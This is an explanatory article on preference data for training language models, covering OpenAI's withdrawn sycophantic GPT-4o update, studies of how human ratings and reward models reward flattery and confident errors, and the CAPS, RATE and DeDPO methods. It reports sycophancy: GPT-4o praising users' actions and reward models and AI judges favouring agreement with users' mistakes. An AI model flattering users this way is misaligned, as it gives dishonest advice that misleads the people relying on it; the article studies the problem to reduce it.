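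Further attempts to use the reward model were less successful. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the winning subject lines. Its lines scored at least as high as the post's opening words 84% of the time, but 72% of those lines were identical to the opening words. They also had ChatGPT write five candidates and chose the one with the highest score. This raised the average score by 42% over a single candidate, but an A/B test found no clear gain in engagement over the simpler choice between two lines. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference between the groups added noise to the test. Nextdoor continued to send some users only the opening words and others only ChatGPT's lines, and each day it compared the reward model's predictions with those users' clicks. It would retrain the model if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

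## The ChatGPT update that passed its A/B tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI had used real users' ratings to train it, and it had done well in an A/B test.

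OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, then gave more detail about training and testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

### What OpenAI changed and tested

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI used this signal in reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but a developer could turn the same ratings into preference pairs by choosing liked answers over disliked ones, and the pairs would have the same biases.

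Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI then A/B tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Internal testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

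The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The second reward model that Meta used to check AdLlama had a similar limitation.

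### What caused the sycophancy

In its first account, OpenAI said plainly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it stated as fact that it had added the thumbs signal, that the tests had missed the problem, and that managers had released the model despite the testers' doubts, but it presented the causes as an early assessment. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

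Training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two would directly test whether the signal contributed to the problem. Neither account reports such a test or gives figures for sycophancy or the A/B results. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible but unproven contributor.

Testing each change alone isn't enough, because changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. As an invented example, suppose the original reward for a candid answer is 0.5 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this gap by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the candid answer by 148 with none of the changes, 20 with one and 2.7 with two. With all three, it multiplies them by 0.37, so flattery becomes more common.

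### When people approve of worse advice

Users may have given sincere ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The model endorsed the participant's actions in only half of the conditions. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

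| Outcome after the live conversation | Difference with the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −10% |

This was a true A/B test. A developer using it to label preference pairs would have marked the sycophantic answer as chosen under the first two measures and rejected under the last, and adding participants would not have resolved this conflict.

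The experiment measured intentions, not whether people later apologised. Its comparison model disapproved of users' actions instead of staying neutral, and some participants may have been in the right. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The sycophantic answers reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 21 to 28%, and participants still rated those answers as better.

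The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example from the study in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The person who asked might well prefer GPT-4o's reply, though other visitors to the park would not.

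In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million user conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

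This is a correlation, and people may rate conversations about relationships differently from those about code. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an AI. Still, some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and they could not have expressed that regret in a rating given when the draft appeared.

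Thumbs ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like an answer and 5% of them click thumbs-up, while the other 400 dislike it and 2% of them click thumbs-down. Then 79% of the ratings will be positive, although only 60% of users liked the answer. Random assignment does not solve this, because it balances who receives each model but not who rates it. A flattering model could get a higher share of positive ratings just by making satisfied users more likely to click.

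### How agreement becomes a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when human comparisons will make a model more sycophantic. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, which an answer can either agree with or correct. Only pairs with one answer of each kind show whether raters prefer agreement, so the result depends on those pairs.

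For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the average of these log-odds is positive, the learned reward will favour agreement on average, and a small amount of training to maximise it will increase sycophancy. The average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.20 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. The analysis starts from the same ideal solution as DPO, so the result should also hold for DPO in the ideal case.

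Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

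They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and there, choosing from more answers made the result less sycophantic. On the large minority of prompts where they favoured agreement, it made the result more sycophantic.

Raters may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. An inexpensive experiment could test it by having one group write the prompts and then comparing that group's ratings of the answers with a second group's.

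### Paid raters and confident answers

Hiring raters avoids some of these problems, but paid raters have their own biases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied these biases in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now old. In a first experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten types of error, while another group rated the overall quality of the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an answer containing them could still score well.

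In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
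| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what the experiment was about. They also checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their error rates are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative answers is too large to be due to chance. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68.

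If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one, DPO will train the model to favor the confident answer. Building the pair by planting a factual error in the rejected answer avoids this problem.

### What preference datasets reward

Hosking and colleagues chose which features to examine, so they could have missed others. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features automatically, and applied it to seven preference datasets. The method first converts both answers in each pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture how the answers tend to differ. About four are active for a typical pair. A language model uses examples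 to describe each feature in words, and a separate check removes descriptions that don't fit new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to whether an answer is preferred, after controlling for length.

Some of the results are below. A change of +19 points means that answers with the feature had a win rate 19 points higher than answers without it.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
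|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| SHP (Reddit) | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

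The Chatbot Arena result supports Ivison and colleagues' suspicion about why training on its votes made a model less safe. Movva and colleagues inspected the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. HH-RLHF raters tended to prefer answers that refused such requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on conflicting preferences.

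These results are only correlations. The examples suggest that the sustainability result arose because answers brought up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these pairs might still learn to avoid sustainability, even with users who ask about it.

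The features also leave some preferences unexplained. They predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a language model to propose principles that explain the choices. When Movva and colleagues compared the two methods across five datasets, 43 of the 50 leading features from their own method significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier one.

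### Disagreement about taste

Raters can disagree because someone made a mistake or because they want different things. Hosking and colleagues collected repeated judgements on 200 pairs of answers and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual questions have right answers, so much of the disagreement about errors probably came from differences in effort or knowledge.

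Formatting preferences, by contrast, differ from person to person. The Community Alignment dataset identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how strongly each feature affected different people's choices. Annotators disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This minority had labelled their pairs correctly, so asking them to be more careful would not change their choices.

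Showing people the same pair again later can help distinguish taste from random error. If they make the same choice but still disagree with other raters, they probably differ in taste. If they often contradict themselves, more of the disagreement is random error.

DPO treats both kinds of disagreement alike. Suppose 82% of annotators always choose lists and 18% always choose paragraphs. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a list by (82/18)¹⁰, or about 4 million, so the minority would almost never get paragraphs. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem when it said one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

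Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations per annotator to learn how much each one liked paragraphs, but this raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by at most 1.1%. They recommend personalising only low-risk features such as formatting. A model that also adapted to each user's politics or wish for praise could become more sycophantic.

### Finding and reducing the faults

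Constructed pairs are still not a general replacement for human judgement, because they only repeat their designer's assumptions, and human comparisons can show that those assumptions are wrong. Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals, for example, was found in their votes rather than decided in advance by the developers, and an analyst could then decide what to do about it. People also noticed the problem with GPT-4o, first the expert testers and then users after the release.

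For sycophancy, though, the designer's assumption would have been better than the users' ratings, because OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. A developer could write flattering versions of candid answers and mark them as rejected, and the labels would be right even if users liked the flattery. But someone would have to think of doing this, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time without adding a test for it to the release process.

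Raters can also disagree with a designer only about features that differ between the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differed more in content. A developer who inspects such differences before paying for labels could avoid collecting votes on features they didn't mean to test.

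Once a developer knows about a bias, correcting it may not require many label changes. Movva and colleagues reversed the voters' labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss in its other abilities.

Instructions can change what human ratings capture. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, people who had checked an answer against a list of specific errors also gave it an overall score. Their scores tracked almost every type of error more closely than scores from people who had not seen the list. But the list again reflects a designer's view of what matters. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained annotators, who might catch more factual errors, but did not test this.

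OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term outcomes are closer to what a developer wants, but they are slow and expensive to measure. Suppose that after a month, 80% of users still think the old model's advice was good, compared with 79% for a new model. A test would need more than 25,000 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could collect that many, but most developers could not. The result also would not show which answers were bad advice, so it would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for labelling preference pairs.

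## Checking that a generated pair shows the intended difference

A preference pair with a flattering rejected answer discourages flattery only if flattery is the main difference between the two answers. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called CAPS to check this.

A preferred answer that cites primary sources may also be clearer and longer than the rejected one, so DPO might teach length instead of citation. CAPS starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and looks for pairs in which meeting the criterion seems to explain why one answer is better.

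### How CAPS selects a pair

A model first writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, usually ten per criterion. Models of several sizes then produce 20 answers to each prompt. None of the models is told to write a bad answer, so the method relies on some of the 20 meeting the criterion and others missing it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer from 1 to 10 in two roles. As the criterion judge, it scores how well the answer meets the criterion. As the blind judge, it scores overall quality without access to the criterion. It gives each score three times, and CAPS takes the median. CAPS counts answers with a criterion score above 7 as meeting the criterion and those below 7 as failing it, and leaves out answers that score exactly 7.

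The Empirical Activation Test then decides whether to keep the prompt. It compares the blind scores of the two groups using Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

$$d = \frac{\bar{B}_{\text{meets}} - \bar{B}_{\text{fails}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the groups' average blind scores, and s is the typical spread of scores within a group. If the averages are 8 and 7 and the spread is 1, d is 1. CAPS keeps prompts with a d between 0.5 and 2.0. A request for a poem would probably fall below the lower limit on the citation criterion, because citing sources wouldn't make a poem better. The upper limit removes prompts where the difference is obvious, such as answers in the wrong language. It also removes prompts where d is large only because the scores within each group barely vary. If three answers all score 7 and three others all score 6, the spread is zero and d is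 infinite, although the groups are only one point apart.

The Attribution Ratio applies to individual pairs. Gap A is the difference between the two answers' criterion scores, and gap B is the difference between their blind scores:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\text{gap A}}{\max(\text{gap A},\ \text{gap B})}$$

CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. In one pair that Wang and colleagues print, an unregistered art studio can't repay a loan, and the lender wants the money from the painter who founded it. Both answers hold the painter liable. The chosen answer cites the article of China's Civil Code that makes founders of such organisations liable, while the rejected one relies on a rule that applies only to companies. The criterion scores are 9 and 5 and the blind scores are 9 and 7, so the gaps are 4 and 2 and the ratio is 1. If another pair had gaps of 2 and 5, the ratio would be 0.4, and CAPS would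 drop the pair because most of the difference in quality seems to come from something other than the criterion.

The blind judge must also score the chosen answer at least 6 and 1 to 5 points above the rejected one. CAPS ranks the remaining pairs by the ratio times gap B and keeps up to five for each prompt. The later DPO training does not use the criterion.

### Results in three fields

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on general, medical and legal pairs. They compared them with models trained on about 35,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

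| Benchmark | CAPS pairs used | Before DPO | HelpSteer3 | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 20,000 | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 20,000 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 20,000 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 2,000 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PLawBench (legal) | 6,000 | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| MSLR (legal) | 6,000 | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 |

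CAPS also scored higher than HelpSteer3 on all six benchmarks with the larger Qwen3-14B. Every score comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. IFBench, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, has 300 prompts, and a program rather than an AI judge checks whether each answer follows the instructions. CAPS leads HelpSteer3 on IFBench by eight prompts, or about 2.7 points, while a score near 35% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Its gain over the untrained model is less likely to be due to chance.

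The criteria came from human comparisons in HelpSteer3, so the general results do not show that synthetic data can replace such comparisons. Wang and colleagues extracted the criteria with a tool that Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. For each pair, a model proposes a criterion that could explain why the preferred answer won. It then checks whether a judge using that criterion picks the same answer, and revises the criterion if not. The 20,000 CAPS pairs therefore contain information from about 35,000 human choices and could also contain the annotators' biases.

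CAPS had a smaller advantage in a closer comparison. Using only 5,000 of the HelpSteer3 criteria, CAPS scored 30.3 on IFBench with 3,000 pairs and 32.3 with 6,500. Training directly on HelpSteer3 gave 30.3 with 5,000 pairs and 31.3 with 10,000. Doubling the CAPS pairs to 13,000 did not improve its score further.

The legal results are better evidence that CAPS can work without human comparisons, since its criteria there came from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law. However, HelpSteer3 is a weak baseline for them because it isn't a legal dataset. In medicine, CAPS matched HelpSteer3 with far fewer pairs, but they were expensive. The medical run needed 896,320 answers and almost 5.4 million judge calls, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents for each pair it kept. This is close to the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human comparison.

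### How much the two tests contribute

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on pairs selected in simpler ways from the same kind of answers. For the last three rows, they removed parts of CAPS one after another.

| How the pairs were selected | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
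| Full CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| Without ranking by the ratio | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Also without the ratio's cut-off | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| Also without the Empirical Activation Test | 28.7 | 46.2 |

Using both judges worked better than using either alone. The two tests seem to matter for IFBench, where the gain fell from 9.3 points to 3.0 without them. For law, the gain fell only from 6.6 points to 4.9, so most of it probably came from the criteria, the prompts and the scoring. Each step on IFBench is a difference of only five to eight prompts, again from single runs, so the order of the rows is more convincing than the size of any one step.

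The Empirical Activation Test is noisy because it uses at most 20 answers. Suppose a criterion has no effect on quality, and the blind scores are independent and normally distributed. If the answers split into two groups of ten, d will still fall between 0.5 and 2.0 about 14% of the time. If two answers meet the criterion and 18 fail it, this will happen about 25% of the time.

The Attribution Ratio removes fewer pairs than its definition suggests. The judges give whole-number scores, so an answer that meets the criterion scores at least 8 and one that fails it scores at most 6. Gap A is therefore at least 2, and the other limits keep gap B at 5 or less. The ratio can fall below 0.6 only if gap A is 2 and gap B is 4 or 5.

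The ranking score also simplifies:

$$\text{AR} \times \text{gap B} = \min(\text{gap A},\ \text{gap B})$$

CAPS thus ranks a pair with gaps of 4 and 4 above a pair with gaps of 4 and 1, even though the second pair may differ little except on the criterion. This may be good for training, since it favours pairs that both judges consider clearly different, but it doesn't identify the pairs with the fewest unwanted differences.

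In the medical run, varying the ratio's cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8 changed the HealthBench score by only 0.2 points. Removing the ratio lowered the score from 45.3 to 44.6. With the other limits in place, a cut-off of 0.4 excludes almost nothing, so this small drop probably reflects the ranking or chance.

### What a ratio of 1 can hide

A high ratio doesn't show that the criterion caused the difference in quality. Suppose the larger models in the pool cite sources more often and write more clearly, and the blind judge scores only clarity. Answers with citations will still have higher blind scores on average, so the prompt can pass the Empirical Activation Test. A pair with gaps of 4 and 3 then gets a ratio of 1, although all three points of gap B come from clarity. Citations weren't assigned to answers at random, so they are confounded with clarity, which is the same problem that makes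 click logs misleading.

Wang and colleagues argue that the ratio filters out pairs in which the models' styles differ more than their compliance with the criterion. This works only when the style difference pushes gap B well above gap A. To test whether the gains came from copying stronger models, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such models' answers to the HelpSteer3 prompts, and its IFBench score fell slightly. But Geng and colleagues found that supervised training can fail where DPO on a stronger and a weaker model's answers succeeds, so a better control would label pairs from the same pool by model size.

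One of the printed pairs has the problem that CAPS is meant to solve. The prompt asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion calls for varied and complete alternatives. The rejected answer has five near-identical phrases. The chosen answer has about twice as many, with more variety, and ends with a remark about how natural and polite they are. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1. The extra phrases are arguably part of the criterion, but the closing remark isn't, and DPO could learn to favor either.

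The criterion score may include general quality. Researchers call this a halo effect when a human examiner's overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found the same effect in AI essay markers, and scoring each quality in a separate call halved it in one test. CAPS uses separate calls, which should help, but a clear and fluent answer might still get too much credit for its citations. Sunkavalli also found that repeated scoring didn't make a judge more accurate, so taking the median of three scores wouldn't correct this.

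### A model in place of readers

Both judges are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different instructions, so the blind judge may not be the independent check on the designer's criterion that it is meant to be. If the model is biased toward a certain style, that style can raise both scores.

The prompt also gives the blind judge a strong hint about the criterion. CAPS tells the model that writes general prompts that ignoring the criterion "should lead to a weak answer". The thank-you prompt asks for "more than one choice" and "a full set of options", so a judge who reads it hardly needs to see the criterion. The Empirical Activation Test can therefore show that the criterion matters for prompts written to require it, but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

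Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 pairs. The new ratios correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.84, and the top 30% of pairs stayed the same. The selection is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of DeepSeek-V3.2.

Readers might still disagree with the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave judges from several companies the same criteria and compared their scores with human ratings. On answers from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, the judges' average agreement was 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with people. Both figures are a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. Noise in the human ratings could explain part of the gap. So could a shared tendency to score harshly, though that would cancel out when CAPS subtracts one score from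 another. But the judges also made the same mistakes far more often than independent judges would.

The medical example shows that a blind judge can miss an important error. A patient worried about muscle damage asks which drug avoids that risk. The criterion is to recommend omega-3 fatty acids. The rejected answer recommends fenofibrate, which can damage muscle, yet the blind judge gives it 6 out of 10. The criterion judge gives it 1, because the criterion contains the right answer.

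### Rewriting an answer twice

A more direct way to isolate a feature is to change it and leave the rest of the answer alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *RATE* to measure how much a feature affects a reward model's score. But a model asked to change one feature usually changes others too. GPT-4o, for instance, tends to correct spelling mistakes whatever else it is asked to change.

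RATE corrects for this by rewriting the answer a second time to restore the original feature. It then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

$$\text{effect} = R(y_{\text{restored}}) - R(y_{\text{removed}})$$

R is the reward model's score, y_removed is the rewrite without the feature, and y_restored is the second rewrite, which adds the feature back. The rewriter corrects the spelling in both texts, so that change cancels out.

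Reber and colleagues tested RATE on film reviews by adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores for the errors but not for the first letter. One of the reviews with errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this review is zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the number of errors increased, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate.

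The method is unbiased if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if they affect the score by the same amount either way. Citations would probably violate the first assumption, because a model can easily delete references but may invent them when it puts them back without seeing the originals. Features such as length or tone are better suited to this method, although rewriting for tone can also go wrong. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, GPT-4o wrote "annoyingly the same size".

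The correction can change conclusions about a model. For several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from other features correlated with length. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

For CAPS, RATE could estimate how much a criterion affects the blind judge's decisions when clarity and length stay roughly the same. The two rewrites could also serve as a preference pair. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly describes training reward models on rewrites that weaken a single quality.

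*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a related check. A model proposes a behaviour that might explain why one answer scored higher. The check adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. Poor rewriting may have caused some failures, but the result suggests that comparing two finished answers is an unreliable way to work out why one scored higher.

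A pair made by revising an answer can still differ in unintended ways. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a stronger model makes small improvements to an answer from the model being trained, and the revised version becomes the chosen one. In the paper's example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three. It also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which DPO would reinforce along with the correction.

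RATE measures a reward model's preferences, so it can't show what readers want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 pairs for each of five features, including length, jargon and sycophancy, and had three people judge each pair. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. AI judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

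This could be a serious problem for a developer who uses CAPS to discourage flattery. CAPS keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion get higher blind scores. If the blind judge prefers flattery, a criterion against it will fail the Empirical Activation Test on most prompts, and CAPS will discard the pairs the developer needs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not one of the judges in that study and may not share their preference, but its agreement with other AI judges wouldn't show whether it does.

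## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A sample of human labels can both reveal a bias that AI judges share and correct it during training. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, DeDPO, on image generators.

In DeDPO, an AI labels every pair and people label a random subset. DeDPO calculates the DPO loss on that subset with the human labels and again with the AI labels. The human-label loss minus the AI-label loss estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss on a typical pair, and DeDPO adds this difference to the AI-label loss for the whole dataset.

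*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) popularized the same idea for estimating averages. The method averages a model's predictions over a large sample, then subtracts the model's average error, measured on a small sample with known outcomes. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians already had this method under another name.

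### The objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(g_i, a_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H} \big[\,\ell(g_i, h_i) - \ell(g_i, a_i)\,\big]$$

N is the number of pairs, and H is the random subset of n pairs that people labelled. The AI label aᵢ is 1 if the AI prefers the first image and 0 if it prefers the second, and hᵢ is the human label. The model being trained implies a probability gᵢ = σ(mᵢ) that the first image is preferred, where mᵢ is the DPO margin in favour of that image. The loss ℓ(g, z) = −z log g − (1 − z) log(1 − g) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with label z.

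Only the margin is different for images. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, so the margin instead compares how much the model has improved on the reference model at removing noise from each of the two images.

To see why the correction works, let L_AI be the expected loss with AI labels and L_human the expected loss with human labels. The first average has expectation L_AI. Because the subset is random, the second has expectation L_human − L_AI. The sum is

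$$L_{\text{AI}} + (L_{\text{human}} - L_{\text{AI}}) = L_{\text{human}}$$

This holds however bad the AI labels are, provided the AI labeller has not learned from the human labels in the sample. A labeller that had memorised those labels would make no errors on the sample, so the correction would be zero and its errors on the other pairs would remain.

### A small example

Suppose each of 5,000 pairs contains a photorealistic image and a stylised one. People prefer the photorealistic image in 60% of pairs. The AI's only mistake is picking the stylised image in a third of those pairs. It therefore picks the photorealistic image in 40% of all pairs and agrees with people on 80%.

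People label 1,250 random pairs. If the sample is typical, they choose the photorealistic image 750 times and the AI chooses it 500 times, a difference of 20 percentage points. Adding this to the AI's 40% gives the correct 60%.

| Labels used | Share for the photorealistic image | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| People, all 5,000 pairs | 60% | 0.41 |
| AI, all 5,000 pairs | 40% | −0.41 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, pooled | 45% | −0.20 |
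| The same, with half the total weight on each source | 50% | 0 |
| AI labels with the correction | 60% | 0.41 |

Pooling the AI and human labels still trains the model towards stylised images. Giving the human labels extra weight removes that bias but doesn't restore the correct preference.

DeDPO is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Pairs that people haven't labelled keep their AI labels, and each human-labelled pair gets the label a + (N/n)(h − a). In the example, N/n is 4. The 250 pairs on which the AI wrongly rejected the photorealistic image get a label of 4 instead of 1, because each also represents three similar mistakes that nobody checked.

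When a pair has a label of 4, its loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a model that memorised the 250 pairs could keep lowering its loss without changing its general preference. The correction works best when the model has to treat similar pairs alike. Pham and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that margins are bounded. Their experiments used short training runs of 100 or 1,000 updates. Each batch had equal numbers of human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs, which lowers the multiplier from 4 to 2.

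### Results on image generators

Pham and colleagues took 5,000 image pairs each from Pick-a-Pic v2, which records the choices of people using a public image-generation website, and HPDv2, which contains annotators' rankings. In each dataset, they kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label the other 3,750. The table gives the trained generators' average PickScore, a reward model's estimate of how much people will like an image. Scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds.

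| Training labels | Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same, with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

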